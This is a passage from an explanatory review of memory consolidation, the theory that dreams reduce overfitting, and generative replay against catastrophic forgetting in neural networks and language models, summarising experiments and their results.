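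Sun and colleagues reply that predictability, not detail, determines what the cortex learns. Most coincidences are also details, so ordinary memories are rarely useful for telling the two explanations apart. A better test would use details that recur reliably. If Sun and colleagues are right, memories of these details should become independent of the hippocampus.

A memory might also stay in the hippocampus because the brain fails to transfer it. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* describes a model in which more direct connections gradually learn what a longer hippocampal route already does. In this model, limits on the transfer leave some memories dependent on the hippocampus for life, whether or not moving them would have helped the animal.

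*Remote memory in a Bayesian model of context fear conditioning (BaconREM)* argues against permanent storage in the hippocampus, because memories should start to interfere with one another as they accumulate there. The notebook avoids this only because it holds few memories for its size: 100 patterns in 2,000 units in the main simulations. A person accumulates coincidences for decades, so the theory needs either a very large hippocampus or some way to forget.

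### Tests and extensions

The most direct support comes from a brain-imaging experiment by Sweegers and colleagues (2014), in which people learned where faces belonged on a screen. Some positions followed a hidden rule and others were random. Over time, communication between a face area and a spatial area of the cortex appeared to strengthen for the rule-based positions and weaken for the random ones. Regulated consolidation predicts this difference, but the experiment lacked a rigorous statistical test of it.

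In 2023 Janelia Research Campus, where the project was based, described the next step as testing whether the theory can predict how much a memory will consolidate. Experiments on related ideas have mostly been discouraging:

- *Neural Mechanisms of Learning and Consolidation of Morphologically Derived Words* expected Hebrew speakers to consolidate new words faster when the words followed a rule. The rule made word meanings easier to learn, but behavioural tests found no difference in consolidation.
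- *No Effects of Predictability on Word-Meaning Priming and Incidental Memory* reports null results from a series that included a comparison of 12 hours with and without sleep.
- Raykov et al. (2026), in *Predictions and declarative memory encoding*, found little support for a theory that the prefrontal cortex encodes expected information and the hippocampus unexpected information.

None of these tests is decisive. The SNR depends on reliability across experiences, and a word can be surprising in one sentence but still have a reliable meaning. A stronger test would be to teach animals several rules of known reliability and then switch off the hippocampus at different delays.

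Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Why the Brain Consolidates*, extend the theory by changing what the cortex learns from. They argue that Sun's model explains when to consolidate but not why the memory itself should change. In their account, offline processing removes details of an experience X that don't help predict its outcome Y. For a restaurant visit, this would mean losing the lighting and keeping what predicts a good meal. If Z is the stored memory, the processing should reduce I(X; Z | Y), the information the memory holds about the experience beyond what the outcome provides. They show that reducing it lowers an upper limit on the gap between performance on old and new cases. Networks trained on such compressed memories have less noise to fit, so they should be able to use more replay safely. But the compression process must also learn which details matter, and in one simulation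 it learned this from known outcomes in a separate part of the data.

### A notebook that never changes

Sun's notebook returns almost exactly what it stored, however long replay continues, but real hippocampal memories change. In *Systems consolidation reorganizes hippocampal engram circuitry*, Ko, Rong, Ramsaran and colleagues (2025) found that the hippocampal circuits holding a fear memory in mice reorganize over time as the memory becomes more general. An animal's memory may therefore lose precision even when the animal still relies on its hippocampus.

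The model also stores all its experiences at the start and adds none during consolidation, so it can't show whether stopping consolidation of one memory early protects or harms the others.

Most importantly, the student never trains on its own samples, but compares each prediction with the teacher's output. Replaying only the student's own predictions would change nothing, as in the coin example, but a mixture of predictions and true records would be harder to detect. In *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, for example, existing knowledge shapes an episode from the moment it is stored. If the student's expectations had altered the notebook's records in this way, the records would make the world look more predictable than it is. Testing the student on held-out memories would not reliably reveal the problem, because those memories would contain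 the same expectations.

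## Dreams as protection against overfitting

Stopping replay early keeps a learner from fitting the noise in its experiences. Distorting those experiences during training can have a similar effect, and Hoel (2020), in *The Overfitted Brain*, proposed that dreams evolved to do this, with their strangeness providing the distortion. Mathematically, the effect holds for small distortions, and some artificial networks learn better with a dream-like phase in training. The evidence from people is weaker. A recent test on a language-model agent found no benefit, though the agent was a poor stand-in for a dreaming brain.

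### Hoel's argument

Hoel observes that a day is a small and repetitive sample of the world, so a brain that learns from it may overfit. Engineers reduce overfitting in artificial networks by training them on distorted data. Dreams look like distorted versions of waking life, so Hoel concludes that they reduce overfitting in the brain.

The claim about daily experience is hard to dispute. In *The overfitted brain hypothesis*, a commentary on Hoel, Prince and Richards (2021) give the example of recognizing a coworker in an unfamiliar place. Someone who has met the coworker only at the office has to work out which parts of the office scene belong to the person and which to the office.

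It is less clear that brains overfit in practice. Hoel cites an experiment in which people who trained too long on a visual texture task got worse at it until sleep restored their performance. But an overfitted learner should do well on the task it practised and badly on new ones. These people got worse at the practised task, so some kind of fatigue could also explain the result.

Large networks also don't always overfit. Mitra (2021), in *Fitting Elephants*, points out that deep networks can fit noisy data exactly and still predict new cases well. Sloman, a computer scientist, argues that people may likewise have more capacity than a task needs, which would let them both memorize examples and learn the pattern. In the teacher–student model, overfitting was worst when the number of experiences equalled the number of weights. A brain has far more synapses than it has experiences in a day,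 so it may be well away from that point.

Hoel supports the claim about distortion by matching features of dreams to methods engineers use. Dreams contain less detail than waking life, much as dropout switches off random inputs during training. They are also hallucinatory, which resembles domain randomization, in which engineers randomly warp the training inputs. A network that learned to solve a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand needed this method. Dreams also take the form of stories, which Hoel attributes to random activity that starts high in the brain's hierarchy, where people understand the world as events, and spreads downwards. An animal that distorted its own senses while awake would be in danger, so the distortion has to happen during sleep.

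Theorists disagree about how much dreams distort waking life. Hoel estimates that less than 1 to 2 per cent of dream reports have anything to do with a specific remembered episode. The surest way to make people dream about something is to have them do it repeatedly. People who play Tetris for long periods dream about it, but not about any particular game they played. Hoel takes this as a sign that the brain has overfitted to the game and is correcting itself, though repetition might cause such dreams even if they serve no function. *Constructive episodic simulation in dreams* describes the work of other theorists, who see dreams as fairly realistic simulations that are in many ways continuous with waking life.

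The idea has a precursor in *Waking and dreaming consciousness* (2012), where Hobson and Friston argued that dreams must be diverse to keep the brain from overfitting its model of the world to a narrow range of experience.

### Sleep loss and generalization

Hoel's main prediction is that losing sleep should harm generalization more than memorization. He also expects sleep-deprived people to make stereotyped mistakes. He suggests that artificial dreams, shown on video or in virtual reality, might delay some of the harm, and that novels and films might already work this way.

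The best-known evidence for this idea comes from a number task with a hidden shortcut. *Sleep smart* reports that almost three times as many people discovered the shortcut after sleeping as after staying awake. Hoel also cites the 2006 word-pair experiment, but Bailes and colleagues could not reproduce it, and it tested memory for old pairs rather than generalization.

Experiments that measured both memory for specifics and generalization have mostly gone against the prediction. *No evidence for a preferential role of sleep in episodic memory abstraction* reports two experiments. In the first, people learned some associations that were arbitrary and others that followed a regularity. Twelve hours later, those who had slept remembered the arbitrary associations better than those who had stayed awake, but both groups retained the regularities and generalized from them equally well. In the second,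 depriving some people of sleep on the first night after learning had no significant effect on generalization.

Such tests could miss a slow effect. *Sleep Supports the Slow Abstraction of Gist from Visual Perceptual Memories* (Lutz, Diekelmann and colleagues, 2017) used a visual version of the false-memory task. After ten hours, sleep had improved memory for single items but not for gist. A year later, only people who had slept right after learning showed significant knowledge of the gist. But *Long‐Term Visual Gist Abstraction Independent of Post‐Encoding Sleep* later reported that long-term memory for gist did not depend on sleep after learning.

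Even a reliable effect of sleep would not show that dreams caused it, because a sleepless night removes replay and rest as well as dreams. In *Mechanisms contributing to sleep-dependent memory generalization*, Lerner, Pilly and Moustafa (2022) link sleep's role in generalization mainly to non-REM sleep, whereas the most vivid dreams occur in REM. They also say researchers still debate how large the effect is. *REM refines and rescues memory representations* gives REM sleep a larger role and suggests that bursts of arousal during REM add variation to reactivated memories.

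### Why noise on the inputs works like a penalty

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what noisy inputs do to a network. The simplest case is a linear model that predicts a target y as w·x. Each time an example comes up, the training program adds a fresh random vector ξ to the inputs. Its entries are independent, average zero and have variance η². The average squared error is then

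E[(y − w·(x + ξ))²] = (y − w·x)² + η²‖w‖²

The cross term disappears because the noise averages to zero. This leaves the ordinary error plus a penalty on large weights, which amplify the noise. Statisticians call training with this penalty ridge regression, and *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) confirms that for linear regression it is exactly equivalent to training with noise.

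For a network f that need not be linear, Bishop expands the error in powers of the noise. If the noise is small, this gives

error with noise ≈ error without noise + η² × average of Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

The penalty now applies to the slope of the function, so the fitted curve can't swing sharply between neighbouring data points. The expansion also produces a term with second derivatives, which Bishop drops because it averages out at the best fit. This assumes a large data set, but overfitting is mostly a problem with small ones. *Noise-injected neural networks show promise for use on small-sample expression data* mentions that An objected to Bishop leaving out this term, which An regarded as a perturbation.

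Adding noise to the inputs reduces the error in the teacher–student example. The two directions had strengths λ of 2 and 0.1, and unlimited training left a total error of 2.625. Input noise adds the same amount c to the variation in every direction, which multiplies each learned weight by λ/(λ + c). With c = 0.25, the strong direction keeps 89 per cent of its weight and the weak one 29 per cent. The total error falls to 0.825, slightly below the 0.839 from stopping training at the best time.

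Too much noise also suppresses the signal, and at c = 10 the error is back up to 1.68. If the teacher is perfectly predictable, there is no overfitting to prevent, and the same noise that helped before (c = 0.25) raises the error from 0 to 0.52.

The effect of noise on overfitting depends on its kind as well as its amount. In Bishop's derivation, the input changes but the target stays correct. Adding noise to the target instead puts no penalty on the weights and only gives the model more noise to fit. If that noise always shifts the target in the same direction, the model learns the error. If the program distorts each example only once and discards the original, the model can memorize the distortion like any other accidental detail of the data.

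Hoel objects to the theory that dreams replay memories because a sleeping brain has no ground truth, so replay might introduce errors. His own theory has the same difficulty, since nothing in a dream of flying indicates what the right response would have been. Hoel also argues that dreams help because they lie far outside daily experience. Bishop's result covers only small distortions of the training data, so evidence that strong distortions help has to come from experiments.

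### A network with two kinds of dream

*Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming* (Deperrois, Petrovici and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of the visual cortex with two sleep phases, one of which avoids the problem of the missing target. An encoder compresses a 32 × 32 colour image into a code of 256 numbers, and a generator turns codes back into images. A simple memory buffer, which represents the hippocampus, stores the codes.

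In the waking phase, the network receives real images and learns to rebuild each one from its code. The encoder also learns to label these images as coming from outside. In the phase modelled on non-REM sleep, the buffer replays one stored code and the generator makes an image from it. The program then covers parts of the image with grey squares, and the encoder learns to recover the original code. The stored code is a correct target, so only the input is distorted, as in Bishop's derivation.

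In the phase modelled on REM sleep, the program blends two stored codes with random noise, which makes up half of the blend. The generator turns the blend into an image. The encoder learns to label that image as internal, while the generator learns to produce images that the encoder labels as external. Generative adversarial networks, a well-known method for making realistic pictures, also train two networks against each other in this way.

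The network never saw a category label during this training. Deperrois and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to name an image's category from the network's code for it. On new images, the classifier was right about 59 per cent of the time for photographs of objects and animals, and 79 per cent for house numbers, with ten categories in each set. Without the REM phase, accuracy rose much more slowly and stayed significantly lower. Without the non-REM phase, accuracy changed little on intact images but fell much faster as grey squares covered more of the picture.

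Deperrois and colleagues report in their methods that, without the REM phase, accuracy began to drop after about 25 passes through the data, which they suspected was overfitting. Adding random noise to the codes stopped the decline, and they used this improved version for the comparison. As Hoel's idea would predict, dreams seem to have protected this network against overfitting, but plain noise seems to have done so too. Recombining memories mattered less, since REM dreams made from noise alone worked about as well as dreams that mixed noise with memories.

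The dreams supplemented the real images rather than replacing them. Every sleep phase followed a waking phase, over 50 passes through the data. The program blended memories without selecting the useful ones.

The model's dreams came to look more like real images as training went on, whereas Hoel says that human dreams do not become more realistic with age. Prince and Richards consider it a strength of his theory that it doesn't require them to. Both sides cite children's dreams, which start out plain and static. Deperrois and colleagues stress that these dreams become more structured and realistic over time, while Hoel stresses that they become more surprising. The two descriptions may be compatible, because the measure of realism used for the network mostly reflects low-level visual structure, so a surprising image, such as a convincing picture of a flying dog, could still score well.

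In *Learning beyond sensations*, Deperrois, Petrovici and colleagues (2023) proposed contrastive dreaming, in which the brain generates variations on an experience and learns to represent them similarly, while keeping its representations of different experiences distinct. They predict that people who lack REM sleep because of antidepressants, or who cannot form mental images, will have less orderly representations of object categories and learn new categories more slowly.

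### Agents that train on distorted dreams

*Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2024) tested Hoel's idea on agents that learn to play video games. By day, an agent played a limited number of real games, drawn from 200 levels, and built a model that predicted what would happen next. By night, it trained on games imagined by that model, starting from random states. On average, the program distorted one moment in each imagined game by adding random noise, exaggerating the features the agent's vision responded to, or altering the scene to change how good the agent judged it to be.

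The researchers used four games to compare these dreams with undistorted imagination and with further training on recorded gameplay. In games with sparse rewards, agents that had distorted dreams could generalize better to new levels. While dreaming, the agent received no outside information, since even the rewards came from its own model.

*Discovery by Dreaming* (2026) had more mixed results with a fine-tuned network. Used alone, replay lowered the network's performance by 21.4 per cent, edge cases by 14.8 and counterfactuals by 1.0, but the three together raised it by 7.2. The gain appeared only when the trainable part of the network was large enough. A language model that may have known more than the learner wrote the counterfactuals, so the gain may not come from distortion alone.

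Engineers have also borrowed the idea for other purposes. *Online Continual Learning via Spiking Neural Networks with Sleep Enhanced Latent Replay* (2025) adds noise to stored samples in a final sleep phase, and *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) regularizes a repeatedly retrained model with its own samples. In Behrouz and colleagues' dreaming phase for language models, a randomly chosen part of the network adds irrelevant knowledge.

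### Corrupting an agent's memories overnight

*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, November 2026) tested the hypothesis on an agent that keeps its memories as text. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, whose parameters never changed. Each night the agent read the transcript of the day's conversations and rewrote its notes, and the next day it had only the notes.

Zou built three ten-day histories from a collection of long chats. Each day held about 130,000 tokens (words or word fragments), roughly as much language as an American reads or hears in a day. The notes could hold 19,500 tokens after the first night and 117,000 after the tenth. Before each rewrite, Zou's program corrupted 5, 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the messages. One kind of corruption replaced details with plausible wrong ones, or replaced a whole message with one from an earlier day. The other inserted text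 from *Moby-Dick*. These eight combinations, plus a clean rewrite and a version with no rewrite, made ten conditions and 30 runs.

Zou expected corruption to push the notes towards general lessons. After the last night, the agent answered 84 questions per history about what the user had told it. The table gives the average percentage correct, with the standard deviation across the three histories.

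| Turns corrupted | Wrong details | Random text |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean rewrite) | 76 ± 5 | 76 ± 5 |
| 5% | 76 ± 5 | 78 ± 4 |
| 10% | 71 ± 2 | 77 ± 5 |
| 20% | 69 ± 2 | 70 ± 5 |
| 40% | 60 ± 4 | 76 ± 3 |

When the memory simply held the most recent turns without rewriting them, the agent got 14 per cent right. Wrong details did the most harm, and random text had no consistent effect. At the 40 per cent rate, random text affected 40 per cent of the turns that contained an answer, so the lack of a consistent effect was not due to it missing the answers.

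The model had flagged the random text as corrupted and left it out of its notes. In one run that Zou inspected, the notes contained 112 remarks about corrupted material and no text from *Moby-Dick*, although the instructions never mentioned corruption. The notes from a run with wrong details contained one such remark. Wrong details could also override correct ones. When corruption affected some of the turns containing an answer but left at least one intact, the agent answered 79 per cent of questions correctly with random text and 40 per cent with wrong details.

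The transfer test measured whether the agent could apply what it had learned to new tasks. Each history contained 12 facts about the user that were only implied. For example, one user never had more than about 15 minutes at a time, and mentioned having to abandon a half-repotted plant. An agent that had learned this should split later tasks into short parts. After a clean rewrite, the agent acted on 64 per cent of the facts in tasks similar to the original conversations and 53 per cent in different ones. In the corrupted conditions, it acted on 53 to 64 per cent in similar tasks and 36 to 44 per cent in different ones, so no type or amount of corruption improved transfer.

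### Was it a fair test?

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that this agent had little opportunity to overfit. Its weights were fixed, so there were no weight updates for noise to regularize. Notes can still be too specific, but in every condition the model was already instructed to keep the gist and let one-off details fade. The size limit also put little pressure on the agent, which never deleted a whole item and, under the clean rewrite, removed only about 52 details in ten nights.

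The corruption was also the wrong kind to protect against overfitting. Wrong details changed the answer itself, which in Bishop's terms is noise on the target. The agent also saw each corrupted turn only once, without the original. Random text might have worked as input noise, but a model with so much earlier training could filter it out. Dreaming people usually cannot do this because, as Hoel notes, they do not recognize that they are dreaming.

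This reply explains the result but doesn't support the hypothesis. Adults also have decades of knowledge, so if prior knowledge removes the benefit, dreams may do little for them. Zou speculates that learners with less prior knowledge gain more from distorted replay. Children do gain more explicit knowledge than adults from sleeping after they learn a sequence of movements, but the two groups benefit about equally from sleep after learning word pairs. Whatever explains the result, it gives developers of agents with text memories no reason to corrupt the transcripts.

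The transfer test was also too small to rule out a modest effect. If an agent has an even chance of acting on each of 12 facts, its score has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points from chance. The clean rewrite's scores varied between histories by 21 points on similar tasks and 17 on different ones. All eight corrupted conditions scored below the clean rewrite on different tasks, but this is weak evidence of harm because all eight comparisons use the same uncertain baseline.

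Zou plans to fine-tune a small open model each night on clean or corrupted transcripts, which would let its parameters change but leave it with its pretraining. A fairer test would train a small model from scratch, or set its daily experiences in an invented world where ordinary knowledge wouldn't help it spot what is out of place. The experimenter would first need to confirm that the model overfits on clean replay, with recall rising while performance on new tasks falls. The dreams should then distort each experience in several new ways, changing the scene but keeping its lesson true. Clean replay should get the same number of training steps, and another group should use early stopping, in case other ways of limiting overfitting work as well as dreaming. With 300 transfer tasks instead of 12, chance would add less than 3 points of variation.

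A human version could start by training people on an overly repetitive task, as Hoel suggested. Researchers would then disturb REM sleep in one group and an equal amount of non-REM sleep in another, and test everyone on the practised examples and new ones. If Hoel is right, disturbing REM sleep should mainly reduce performance on the new examples.

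## Generative replay in networks that learn tasks in sequence

Mixing old examples with new ones prevents catastrophic forgetting, but developers may no longer have the old ones. In generative replay, a copy of the network saved before the new training generates substitutes. Early versions worked on handwritten digits but failed on photographs, where the generated images were too poor and their errors passed from one generator to the next. In language models, self-generated replay now preserves old abilities about as well as stored data does, at least over short sequences of tasks.

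### Pseudorehearsal with random inputs

Anthony Robins proposed the simplest version, pseudorehearsal, in 1995. Before the network learns something new, the training program feeds it random inputs and records its outputs. The program then mixes these input-output pairs with the new examples. The inputs are meaningless, but the outputs show how the network behaved before the new training, so training on the pairs helps preserve that behaviour.

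A network with two inputs and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows how this works. Suppose the old task was to output 1 for the input (1, 0), and the network learned it with the weights (1, 0). It must now learn to output 3 for the input (1, 1). Gradient descent on the new example alone raises both weights equally and stops at (2, 1). The network then outputs 3 for the new input, as it should, but 2 instead of 1 for the old input.

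Now add random inputs with independent entries, an average of zero and a variance of 1. The expected squared error on the recorded answers is

(w₁ − 1)² + w₂²

which penalizes any change to either weight. If this counts as much as the new example, training ends at about (1.67, 0.67). The network forgets less, answering 1.67 to the old input, but it also learns less, answering 2.33 to the new one.

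Replaying the old input itself works better because the penalty is then only (w₁ − 1)², so training can reach (1, 2), which gets both answers right. Realistic inputs protect the weights the old task used and leave the others free to change, which is the main reason to train a generator.

The network learns nothing about the old task from replay in either case, just as the coin model learned nothing from its own flips. The recorded answers have an effect only once training on the new task starts to change the weights.

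### A generator and a solver

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, replaced the random inputs with samples from a learned generator. Their system has two networks, a generator that produces images and a solver that classifies them. For each new task, the training program:

1. draws images from the old generator,
2. labels them with the old solver's answers,
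3. mixes them with real examples of the new task,
4. trains a new generator on the mixed images and a new solver on the mixed images and labels.

The solver for task i minimizes

r · E[L(Sᵢ(x), y)] + (1 − r) · E[L(Sᵢ(x′), Sᵢ₋₁(x′))]

where L is the loss, x and y are real images and labels from the new task, x′ is a generated image, and r is the weight given to the new task. The real examples of the new task are the only outside information. Nothing selects the generated images, and each new task adds one round.

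To measure how much accuracy is lost through repeated copying, Shin and colleagues trained one solver on real handwritten digits and then four more in sequence, each only on data produced by the previous generator and solver. Accuracy fell from 98.81 per cent for the first solver to 98.56 per cent for the last. They also taught a network the ten digits two at a time. Without replay, it could classify only the latest pair, but with generative replay it did nearly as well as a network that replayed the real old images. Replaying random noise with recorded answers did not help, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit.

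These results are old, and handwritten digits are among the easiest images to generate. Shin and colleagues noticed some loss of performance on photographs of house numbers and warned that the method depends heavily on the generator's quality.

For digits, a little replay helps, even when the generated images are poor. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, found that replaying one image for every 128 new ones beat every replay-free method they tested. Shrinking the generator until its digits looked poor reduced accuracy only moderately. This is probably because keeping an ability is easier than learning it. When they reset the network's weights before each task, it had to relearn the old digits from replay, and such sparse or poor replay was no longer enough.

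### Replaying features instead of images

The same method failed on harder problems. Van de Ven and colleagues gave a network 100 digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different way, and its performance declined rapidly after about 15 tasks. They also trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, ten categories at a time. Generative replay did worse than no protection against forgetting, even when the network was given the group of ten that each test photograph came from.

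Van de Ven and colleagues' main remedy was to replay features instead of pixels. The early layers of an image network turn pixels into features that later layers use to recognize objects. They trained these early layers on a similar set of photographs and then froze them. The generator had to produce only the features that the later layers receive, which is easier than producing a whole photograph. They compared replaying features to how the brain works, since it does not send mental images back to the retina.

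They also built the generator into the classifier and enabled the generator to produce samples of a chosen category. For each category, they turned off a different random part of the generator. They labeled each generated sample with the old network's probabilities for all categories, so an ambiguous sample did not have to be treated as a clear example of one category.

They got the best result by combining this with synaptic intelligence, a method that penalizes changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. The network then chose the right category out of 100 for 34.4 per cent of test photographs. A network that remembered only the last ten categories could score at most 10 per cent. Accuracy was still far below that of joint training, in which the network learns from all the data together. At the time, only methods that stored real images performed acceptably on this test. The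 frozen layers also probably limit how well the network can learn images unlike those it was first trained on.

### Recovering forgotten tasks with noise

The methods described so far replay old material while the network learns a new task. Sleep replay consolidation instead begins after the new training, when the network may already have forgotten the old task. The method grew out of brain simulations. González and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* that sleep changes connections in ways that reduce interference between competing memories.

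Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into an algorithm for ordinary networks in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*. During the sleep phase, each unit either fires or stays silent. The algorithm feeds the network random black-and-white images, in which pixels that were brighter on average during past training are switched on more often. When a unit fires, its connections from units that fired before it get stronger, and those from silent units get weaker. The sleep phase uses no labels or stored images, and the only record of earlier tasks outside the weights is the average brightness of each pixel.

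The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly after five tasks of two categories each. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains photographs in ten categories.

| Training | Digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks only | 19.5 | 19.7 | 19.0 |
| With sleep | 48.5 | 41.7 | 44.6 |
| With 0.75% of old data stored | 79.9 | 55.2 | 39.4 |
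| Stored data and sleep | 86.5 | 67.8 | 58.2 |
| Joint training | 98.0 | 87.9 | 72.4 |

Sleep alone closed between a third and a half of the gap to joint training. Since noise contains almost no information about the old tasks, most of what the network recovered must still have been in its weights. In a small example with four images, the network had forgotten the first two because their pixels activated the output units for the other two more strongly than their own. Sleep weakened those misleading connections, so the correct output units were again the most active.

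This recovery usually lowers accuracy on the newest task. On a set of bird photographs, the network's accuracy before sleep was 5 per cent on the first half of the categories and 95 per cent on the second half. After sleep, it was 63 and 45 per cent. The average of the two rose only from 50 to 54 per cent, so sleep mainly shifted accuracy from the new task to the old one.

A rival method without sleep or stored images did better on digits, at 77 per cent. It lets new training change the weights only in directions that the old tasks do not use, much like the solution (1, 2) in the two-weight network. But developers can add sleep after ordinary training, and it improved results in most cases even when the network also had stored examples.

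### How errors build up in the generator

Deep generative replay discards the real data after each task. The fifth generator therefore learns the first task from images made by the fourth, which learned it from images made by the third. Any error in one generator's images enters the training data for the next, as in model collapse.

Masip, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation*, showed how severe this can be. A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. To train one, a program adds noise to a real image, and the model learns to predict that noise. Ordinary generative replay uses images from the old model in place of real ones. To save computing time, Masip and colleagues limited the old model to two steps for images of clothing and ten for photographs, so its images were somewhat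 blurry. The new model learned to produce similar images, and its successors produced still blurrier ones.

Generative distillation uses the same blurry images but changes what the new model has to predict. If x is a generated image with noise added, the two errors are

ordinary replay: ‖ε − ε_new(x)‖²

distillation: ‖ε_old(x) − ε_new(x)‖²

where ε_old and ε_new are the two models' noise predictions. In ordinary replay, the correct prediction is the one that restores the blurry image. In distillation, it is whatever the old model would have predicted. The old model can still predict fine detail that it had too few steps to draw, so the blurry image serves only as a place to compare the two models.

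Masip and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better. These are the scores after five tasks:

| Training | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks only | 68.8 | 55.8 |
| Ordinary generative replay | 211.8 | 96.4 |
| Generative distillation | 23.5 | 42.3 |
| 100 stored images | 33.3 | 42.3 |
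| 1,000 stored images | 21.6 | 49.6 |
| Joint training | 15.5 | 31.9 |

Ordinary replay gave worse scores than no replay. When the old model took 100 steps instead of two to generate the replay images, the images were better and the score for clothing improved to 57.5, but this was still far worse than distillation with two steps.

Masip and colleagues also gave both models pure noise and trained the new one to match the old one's predictions, which is close to Robins's original method. This scored 38.9 on clothing, much better than ordinary replay, though the images were less varied. Noise may work here because a diffusion model starts from noise whenever it generates an image, whereas a digit classifier doesn't normally receive noise as input.

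These experiments used small images and short sequences. Errors can also build up within a single generated example. *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (2026) describes robots that learn new tasks while replaying generated demonstrations of old ones. The model generates later camera views from its own earlier predictions, and the main bottleneck was that the views got worse over long demonstrations.

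*Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) describes a method that generates demonstrations from the written instruction alone and then corrects them. Robots trained this way succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts on a set of simulated tasks, compared with 68 per cent for a version whose demonstrations started from real camera images. The paper concludes that real starting images can't replace correction. But the version that used them also lacked the filter for inconsistent demonstrations, which may explain much of the difference.

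### Language models as their own generators

Building a good image generator was the hard part of the early methods. A language model is already a generator, since it learns to produce text like its training data. *LAMOL*, a method from 2020, used special tokens to make a language model write examples of its earlier tasks. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) notes that generating examples demands more of the model than replaying stored ones, because the model must be able to reproduce what it knows.

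In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024) used two versions of the model to generate examples of old tasks. The original model, from before any of the new training, takes two examples of an old task and writes more like them. The latest model then rewrites the answers, since unlike the original it has learned the task. Finally, the program groups the results by similarity and keeps typical ones from each group, though random selection worked about as well.

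They taught Llama-2-7b, a model from Meta, five tasks in turn, including answering questions and translating. The score measures how closely the wording of its answers matches reference answers, averaged over all five tasks and three task orders. The model scored 19.0 without rehearsal, 50.3 with replay of 10 per cent of the real data, and 52.2 with self-synthesized rehearsal, close to the 53.1 from joint training. Self-synthesized rehearsal still used some stored data, because the examples shown to the original model came from 1 per cent of the real training set. Examples from outside the training set worked almost as well.

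Rehearsal protected general knowledge less completely. A related model, Alpaca-7b, scored 41.0 per cent on a broad knowledge test before learning the five tasks. Afterwards it scored 34.1 without rehearsal, 37.1 with rehearsal on self-synthesized examples and 36.4 with rehearsal on 10 per cent of the real data.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely, with no examples and only the marker that begins a text as a prompt. In one experiment, they trained a 205-million-parameter model on educational web pages and then on mathematics. Replaying the model's own text prevented forgetting as effectively as replaying the original web pages.

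They also compared two ways of using the replayed text. The new model can learn to predict each word, or it can learn to match the old model's probabilities for every possible next word, using KL divergence as the loss. If the old model wrote the text, the two methods push the weights in the same direction on average, but matching the probabilities makes training less noisy. For example, if the old model gave "blue" a probability of 70 per cent and "grey" 30 per cent, a sample would contain only one of the two words, while the KL divergence would take both probabilities into account.

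The difference was larger when the text came from elsewhere. Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Meta has not released this model's original training data, so the researchers used another model's training data instead. Training the model to predict the words of this text caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model had to learn a new kind of text as well as Verilog. Training it to match the old model's probabilities almost eliminated forgetting, both on this text and on self-generated text.

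Replay can't help a model that has no room for new knowledge. Marek and colleagues trained a model with only 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, which mostly filled its capacity. When it learned more Spanish, its English got worse despite the replay. A similar model that had been trained much less beforehand could improve its Spanish without this loss. Likewise, the two-weight network could learn its second task only because the first had left one weight free.

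### Generated and stored answers compared

A model's own answers can work better than real ones, and *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about why. Their method keeps old prompts but not the answers. A frozen copy of the old model answers the prompts again, and the new model learns to match its probabilities. They tested this on a language model with 219 million parameters that learned two sets of facts in turn.

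| Replayed material | Average loss on both tasks | Increase in loss on the old task | Loss on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's probabilities | 0.237 | −0.006 | 0.314 |
| Old model's answers | 0.291 | 0.085 | 0.332 |
| Stored real answers | 0.336 | 0.078 | 0.429 |

The stored answers protected the old task about as well as the generated ones did, but their average was worse because the model learned the new task less well. Similarly, Huang and colleagues got better results when they kept real questions but replaced the real answers with the model's own. They suggest that real answers differ more from what the model would write, so replaying them makes it learn something extra instead of only maintaining what it already does.

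This also means that the model keeps its mistakes. Li and colleagues point out that the new model's error can be as large as the old model's error plus the change between the two. If this happens at every task, the limit after n tasks is

e₀ + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

where e₀ is the original error and δᵢ is the change during task i. If each task shifts a test score by up to one percentage point, twenty tasks could shift it by twenty. Stored answers do not have this problem, because each round compares the model with the original record.

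A model can also lose ability even when its loss is low. Li and colleagues tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems after further training. The models still gave answers in the right format, but the researchers' method had mixed effects on the smaller model's accuracy and made the larger model less accurate.

Comparisons over more tasks would show whether stored data gains an advantage as errors accumulate. Huang and colleagues tested ten tasks, and self-synthesized rehearsal still beat rehearsal on 10 per cent of the real data, by 63.2 to 61.5. But their program generates examples of each task only once, soon after the model learns it, and keeps them for all later rounds, so the model does not copy any errors in them again at every task.

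Developers with access to the original training data can combine replay of that data with generative replay. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model built on Nemotron 3 Super, whose later-stage training data is public. Its developers mixed some of that data with new answers from the unmodified Nemotron model, so part of the training material did not depend on what the model had retained.

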